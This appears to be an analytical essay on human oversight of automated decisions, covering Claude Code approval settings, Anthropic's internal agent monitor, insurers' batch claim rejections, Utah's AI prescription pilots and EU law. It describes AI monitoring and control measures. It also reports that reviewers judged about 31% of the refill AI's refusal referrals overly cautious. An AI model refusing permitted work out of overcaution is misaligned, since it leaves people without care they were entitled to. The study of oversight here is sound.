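Users can also change the level themselves. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic studied how people used this setting in early 2026, and The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. Among people with 750 sessions or more, the share was above 40%, according to a summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. In sessions with automatic approval, individual actions moved from level 5 to level 7 or 8, although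 the software was the same.

This may reflect growing trust, but some people probably wanted fewer prompts from the start and took a while to change the setting. Anthropic mentions this possibility in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026). The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. They would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February, so the experienced group consists of unusually heavy users.

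Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt. If interruptions were independent and every session had four turns, about 31% of experienced users' sessions would include at least one, compared with about 19% of newer users' sessions. Many people who stop approving each step therefore still monitor Claude's work.

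Shorter work is easier to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch 45 minutes of file edits to catch a possible mistake, so supervision of the longest runs probably depends on the final review.

Keeping the prompts on doesn't guarantee attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving. The software's settings put such a user at level 5, but the user has no more influence than someone at level 7. The older advice depended on people considering each action they had to approve, which becomes less realistic as the number of approvals grows. A few prompts for risky actions, as at Feng, McDonald and Zhang's L4, would probably preserve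 more real control than a prompt for every edit.

Within Anthropic, software now does much of the checking. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, and a monitoring program examined every action before it took effect. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and selects about 50 of the most serious for staff to read. The staff can still overrule an agent.

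## Human oversight when software makes the decision

Anthropic's staff are allowed to overrule an agent, but permission to overrule software only helps people who have the information, time and skill to judge a case, the authority to reject its decision, and no reason to fear doing so.

How much oversight people have depends partly on when they become involved. A picker carries out an instruction. A doctor at an insurance company signs off a recommendation before it takes effect. A shift manager may look through decisions that took effect hours ago. The table describes a typical case of each.

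| | Carries out an instruction | Signs off a recommendation | Reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees the goods or the road, but often not the reason for the instruction | Sees the file, often as the software presents it | Sees a log, and sometimes the outcome |
| Time | Seconds, often with a target to meet | Depends on how many cases are waiting | More per case if only a sample needs review |
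| Skill | Practical knowledge of the job | Professional training, which can fade | The same, if the reviewer still does the work |
| Authority | Little | Full, on paper | Can correct later decisions, but not always undo earlier ones |
| Incentive to disagree | Weak if refusing costs pay or hours | Weak if agreeing is quicker | Depends on who employs the reviewer |

### Carrying out an instruction

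Pickers may see a mistake first but need a supervisor to change the instruction, and couriers who reject an order may get less work.

Pharmacists in Utah are in a much better position. The state is running pilots in which AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacist, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pharmacist can refer any of them to a physician at the company that runs the AI, and the company has to provide a direct line for this.

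On the four-stage model, this looks much like compulsory picking, but pharmacists know about drugs and have a recognised way to object. Machine-directed work can therefore include real oversight if the employer or the law provides for it.

### Signing off a recommendation

Professionals who approve software's recommendations have full formal authority, but some have almost no time to review them. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated the American health insurer Cigna in the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software checked whether each patient's diagnosis was on the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses for the treatment, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

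That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a case, it would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the software speeds up payment for routine treatment and that nobody was denied care, because the patients had already received it. Those patients could still have to pay the bill.

Incentives can weaken review even when reviewers have enough time. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide. An employee could disagree with the algorithm about an individual patient and still meet that target, but not about many patients.

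Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began a related pilot in six states in January 2026. It requires advance approval for 41 services and encourages using AI in the process. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that use of one group of these services, spinal steroid injections, fell by 15.0% relative to baseline, and use of the others by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. To judge the oversight, they would also need to know how often clinicians rejected the software's advice and whether those rejections were correct.

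From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of criticism from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

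A low override rate is not enough to show that reviewers are failing, because the software might usually be right. The rate combines two kinds of override:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of correct recommendations that they change. If the Polish software was wrong in 5% of cases, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of results corrected fewer than a fifth of the errors. If it was wrong in 0.5% of cases, they could have corrected every error.

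Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. The state later reviewed these accusations, which provides a measure of what the agency's reviewers missed. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that 85% of the 40,195 accusations the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 that involved some human contact with the case.

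Cases with human involvement therefore had about half the error rate, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. But wrongly accusing people 44% of the time is still very bad. The staff either couldn't see what was wrong or couldn't act on it.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022) examined 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that all three approaches assume people reliably correct an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility, and that the vast majority of research contradicts this assumption.

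His second objection is that these policies can make things worse. A government may adopt a risky algorithm because it expects officials to catch the mistakes, and the vendors and policymakers responsible for the algorithm then face less pressure when it harms someone. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to test whether their proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review that evidence.

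This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which shouldn't assume that human review works just because a form has a box for the reviewer's signature. But Green's conclusion is about what usually happens, so some reviewers may still do well under better conditions.

### Reviewers who caught errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

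The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could notice when a score didn't fit because they had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary has nothing to compare it with.

Physicians and software have also disagreed in Utah's first refill pilot, run by the company Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from its first five months, when physicians checked every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases the first had questioned.

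The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases and referred them to a physician. Reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Counting both kinds of disagreement, physicians differed from the AI in about 15% of all cases, so they were not approving its decisions automatically.

According to a presentation by the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and the disputed cases generally involved mild risks. Some of the 15% therefore probably reflects ordinary differences of medical opinion. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent evaluation. None of these figures measures how many mistakes the physicians missed.

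### Loss of skill

Review also depends on skills that people may lose when software does more of the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors used it for some examinations and not for others.

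The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

A change in the patients might explain the decline in unaided detection, because the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original rate. Either the AI was not very helpful or something besides lost skill had lowered detection, such as healthier patients or busier doctors. The results are a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors work unaided, but they don't establish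 that AI caused the decline.

If the effect is real, it is a particular problem for plans that begin with close human review and relax it later. The reviewers would get less practice just as the organisation came to rely on them for the rare difficult case. Requiring reviewers to do some work unaided could help, though nobody knows how much would be enough.

### Reviewing decisions afterwards

Someone who reviews decisions after they take effect can take longer over each one and may know how it turned out. A warehouse manager can compare a week of picking routes with the time each took and find a fault that no picker would notice in a single order. This kind of review is good for improving later decisions, but it helps people affected by earlier ones only if somebody can undo the harm.

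Sometimes the first person to check an automated decision is the person it harms. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated benefit debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it. Officials did little checking before the notices went out. People who disagreed had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. In 2020, the government agreed to repay about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts.

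The recipients knew their own earnings best and had a strong incentive to object, but they lacked the authority to stop the process, and many lacked the records or didn't understand the calculation. The scheme's errors were systematic, so properly checking a few hundred notices at the start would probably have exposed them.

### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for a failure because they were nearest to it, even when they had little control over what happened. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that operators absorb blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

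One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. She points out that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and had then returned control to them in an emergency.

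A later case follows the same pattern. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US accident investigators blamed the driver for looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the predictable inattention of people who monitor automation.

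These cases show how blame can shift from an organisation to an individual, but not how often it does. At Cigna, most of the blame fell on the company, since patients sued it rather than the doctors who had signed the rejections. A doctor's signature may protect an employer from some legal challenges but not from bad press. Elish's argument is most convincing when the organisation can present a failure as one person's lapse, which is easier after a single crash than after 300,000 rejected claims.

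Pickers and couriers can also take the blame for a software error. A customer who receives the wrong goods complains about the picker, and a diner whose meal is late may give the courier a low rating. That rating may reduce the courier's future work, even though the software made the mistake.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Most of these issues arise in a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026. An app from Nolla Health analyzes a medical questionnaire and photographs of the patient's face, scores the acne, and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Physicians check its work less closely as the number of patients grows.

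| Patients | What physicians do | Place on the ten-level scale | If the AI makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it goes out | Level 5: the computer acts if a person approves | A physician can stop the prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Review every prescription afterwards | Level 7: the computer acts and always informs a person | The patient may already be using the medicine |
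| From 501 | Check a sample | Level 8: the computer acts and informs a person if asked | Probably nobody looks unless the patient has a problem |

Accounts differ on the details. Utah's AI office says two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, while other descriptions mention one. The office and HealthDay both describe later weekly reviews, then a final monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. These differences affect how long a mistake could last, but not the levels in the table.

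The ten-level scale does not capture some important safeguards. The system would be rated level 8 whether physicians checked 1% of prescriptions or half of them. The level also varies between patients, because the AI does not make the decision for anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It must block or refer these patients.

Even after reaching 100 patients, the company must apply to leave the first phase, and the state requires that physicians and the AI agreed in at least 95% of cases and that the AI missed no compulsory referrals. This is a sensible approach, but agreement alone is a poor measure of safety, because a physician who approved everything without looking would agree with the AI every time.

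A better test would include some prescriptions that the organisers know are wrong and record how many the physicians reject. The state already has outside firms test the AI's safeguards and check its decision records. Also testing the physicians would show whether the first phase provides the protection that justifies it.

Small samples are another limitation. If a share *q* of prescriptions contain a serious error, the probability of seeing none in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 100 prescriptions and a *q* of 3%, this is still about 5%, so a perfect record among the first 100 patients couldn't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. A perfect record among 500 would lower the limit to about 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases in advance, which helps if those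 cases resemble the patients who now use the app.

The final sample is useful for spotting frequent problems but weak at finding rare ones. If the app issues 200 prescriptions in a month and 1% contain a serious error, a 10% sample has only about an 18% chance of including at least one of those errors. Other safeguards therefore matter more at that stage. Patients can speak to a physician free of charge at any time, and a severe reaction must lead to a report within 24 hours and a return to full physician review.

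The plan mostly follows the models' advice. Nolla's chief executive says that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can respond by stopping the treatment. The patient also carries out the decision, can see the result clearly, and has good reason to object if it is bad. The more serious danger is that the AI mistakes another condition for acne or misses a pregnancy, so the compulsory referrals need closer checking than the choice of cream.

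The arrangement for blame is less reassuring, because every prescription carries a physician's name and licence, even in the final phase, when the physician may never see it. This comes close to Elish's crumple zone. The state has reduced the risk by requiring companies to insure themselves against harm from AI and forbidding broad disclaimers of liability in their terms of use.

Utah's refill pilot shows why outside pressure is useful. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state signed it, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot to stop. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Green warns about this reasoning, though Doctronic's reviewers were at least raising objections.

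The state later tightened the rules. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 191 medicines on its list. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines, and it has removed two drugs. It also involved the board in planning the acne pilot, where a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, so at least one overseer has less reason to please the company.

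### The EU AI Act

European law sets general duties instead of using a separate agreement for each product. The AI Act's main rules on oversight cover systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that develop these systems, called providers, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

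Under Article 26, employers and other organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Together, the two articles cover information, skill and authority fairly well. Neither mentions time, although "support" could include it, and neither protects an overseer whose employer thinks they override the system too often.

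Being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and neglects causes of the bias in the system's design and in the setting where people use it. Even if Cigna's doctors had known all about automation bias, they would still have had only 1.2 seconds a case, and a provider can't fix that from outside.

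For most systems, the Act requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but doesn't set a level of automation. In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues say such concepts are still underdefined and suggest using levels of automation to make them more precise. The Act limits the level only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the system can go no higher than level 5. Governments can exempt police and border control from this rule.

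None of these duties applies to workplace software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and workforce management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

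Systems in use before those dates will generally be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. An employer that buys a scheduling system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without complying. Software that changes often is less likely to remain exempt.

### Which workplace software is high-risk

For existing workers, the high-risk category covers AI that makes decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates their performance, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to highly rated workers and lowers the priority of those who decline offers is high-risk. An app that suggests busy areas to couriers is not high-risk, as long as they can ignore the suggestions without being penalised or having it recorded.

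A system usually stays in the high-risk category even if a person makes the final decision. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement matters under the Commission's draft guidelines only for deciding whether the system does something narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. A system can therefore be high-risk at level 4, or fall outside the category at level 10 if it only makes minor decisions, such as which lights to switch off.

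Compulsory picking may or may not count as high-risk. Software that chooses the next shelf from the warehouse layout does not allocate tasks according to anyone's behaviour. If it also scores pickers on their speed, it evaluates performance and is probably high-risk if it is AI. A conventional program that follows fixed rules written by people would not count, even if the picker's work was exactly the same.

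Even when the Act applies, it doesn't give the picker a right to refuse. The employer can make the shift manager the overseer. The employer must tell the picker and the workers' representatives that it is going to use the system, but this doesn't give them the power to change an instruction.

### Data protection and platform work

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers any software that processes personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision under the contract and consent exceptions.

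The word "solely" could have made the article easy to avoid, since a company would only need to have a person sign off on the software's decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

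The score was only a recommendation on the ten-level scale, but the court considered how much it influenced decisions in practice. That is also the best way to judge the sign-offs at Cigna. The court did not settle how often a person has to disagree with recommendations before they stop being decisive. A bank that accepts 99% of scores might have accurate scores and careful staff, or its staff might never check the scores.

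In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar approach to work, finding that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. It also treated some automated decisions about rides and fares as significant enough for Article 22. Sending a warehouse picker to a particular shelf probably isn't significant enough, so Article 22 does little for pickers until the software affects their pay, hours or dismissal.

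The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who work through digital platforms. It covers automated systems that make or support important decisions about work, whether or not they use AI. Platforms must have enough people to oversee these systems, with the competence and authority to override them. The directive also protects those people from dismissal or other punishment for doing so, a protection that the AI Act's two articles do not provide. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

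The directive allows only a person to suspend or close a worker's account, which rules out everything above level 5 for that decision. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. For an individual delivery, the review comes after the work is done, but a courier who gets a dangerous route at 7 pm needs an answer before 7.15. In a country that missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, workers will generally have to wait for that law before they can rely on the directive against a private company.

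### The gap for ordinary workplaces

None of these three laws was written mainly for a warehouse employee who follows instructions from conventional software. An older law, the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, may be more useful in an emergency. Whether a person or software gives the instructions, the directive protects employees who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, and it requires employers to consult workers about how new technology will affect their safety.

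| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the software be AI? | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies to workplace systems from 2 December 2027 | Yes | AI that evaluates workers, or allocates tasks by their behaviour | Routes based only on the layout of the warehouse, and most older systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | No | Automated decisions with serious effects, including scores that others follow closely | Most single instructions, and decisions in which a person has real influence |
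| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | No | Important decisions about people who work through platforms | Ordinary warehouses, shops and offices |
| 1989 health and safety directive | In force through national laws | No | Dangerous work, and consultation on new technology | Instructions that are wrong or restrictive but safe |

Many workers managed by software could fall outside the AI Act. The OECD points out that the Act covers only some of this software, because much of it isn't AI. It adds in the same brief that the president of the European Commission has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, and that a new law might cover transparency, workers' data and limits on what employers may collect.

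Some national laws already give workers a collective say. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A handheld scanner that records every pick would normally count, whatever software it runs. In return for its consent, the council can bargain for a button that reports an empty shelf, or for the right to change the order of stops. Pickers in a workplace without a council have to ask their manager for such changes.
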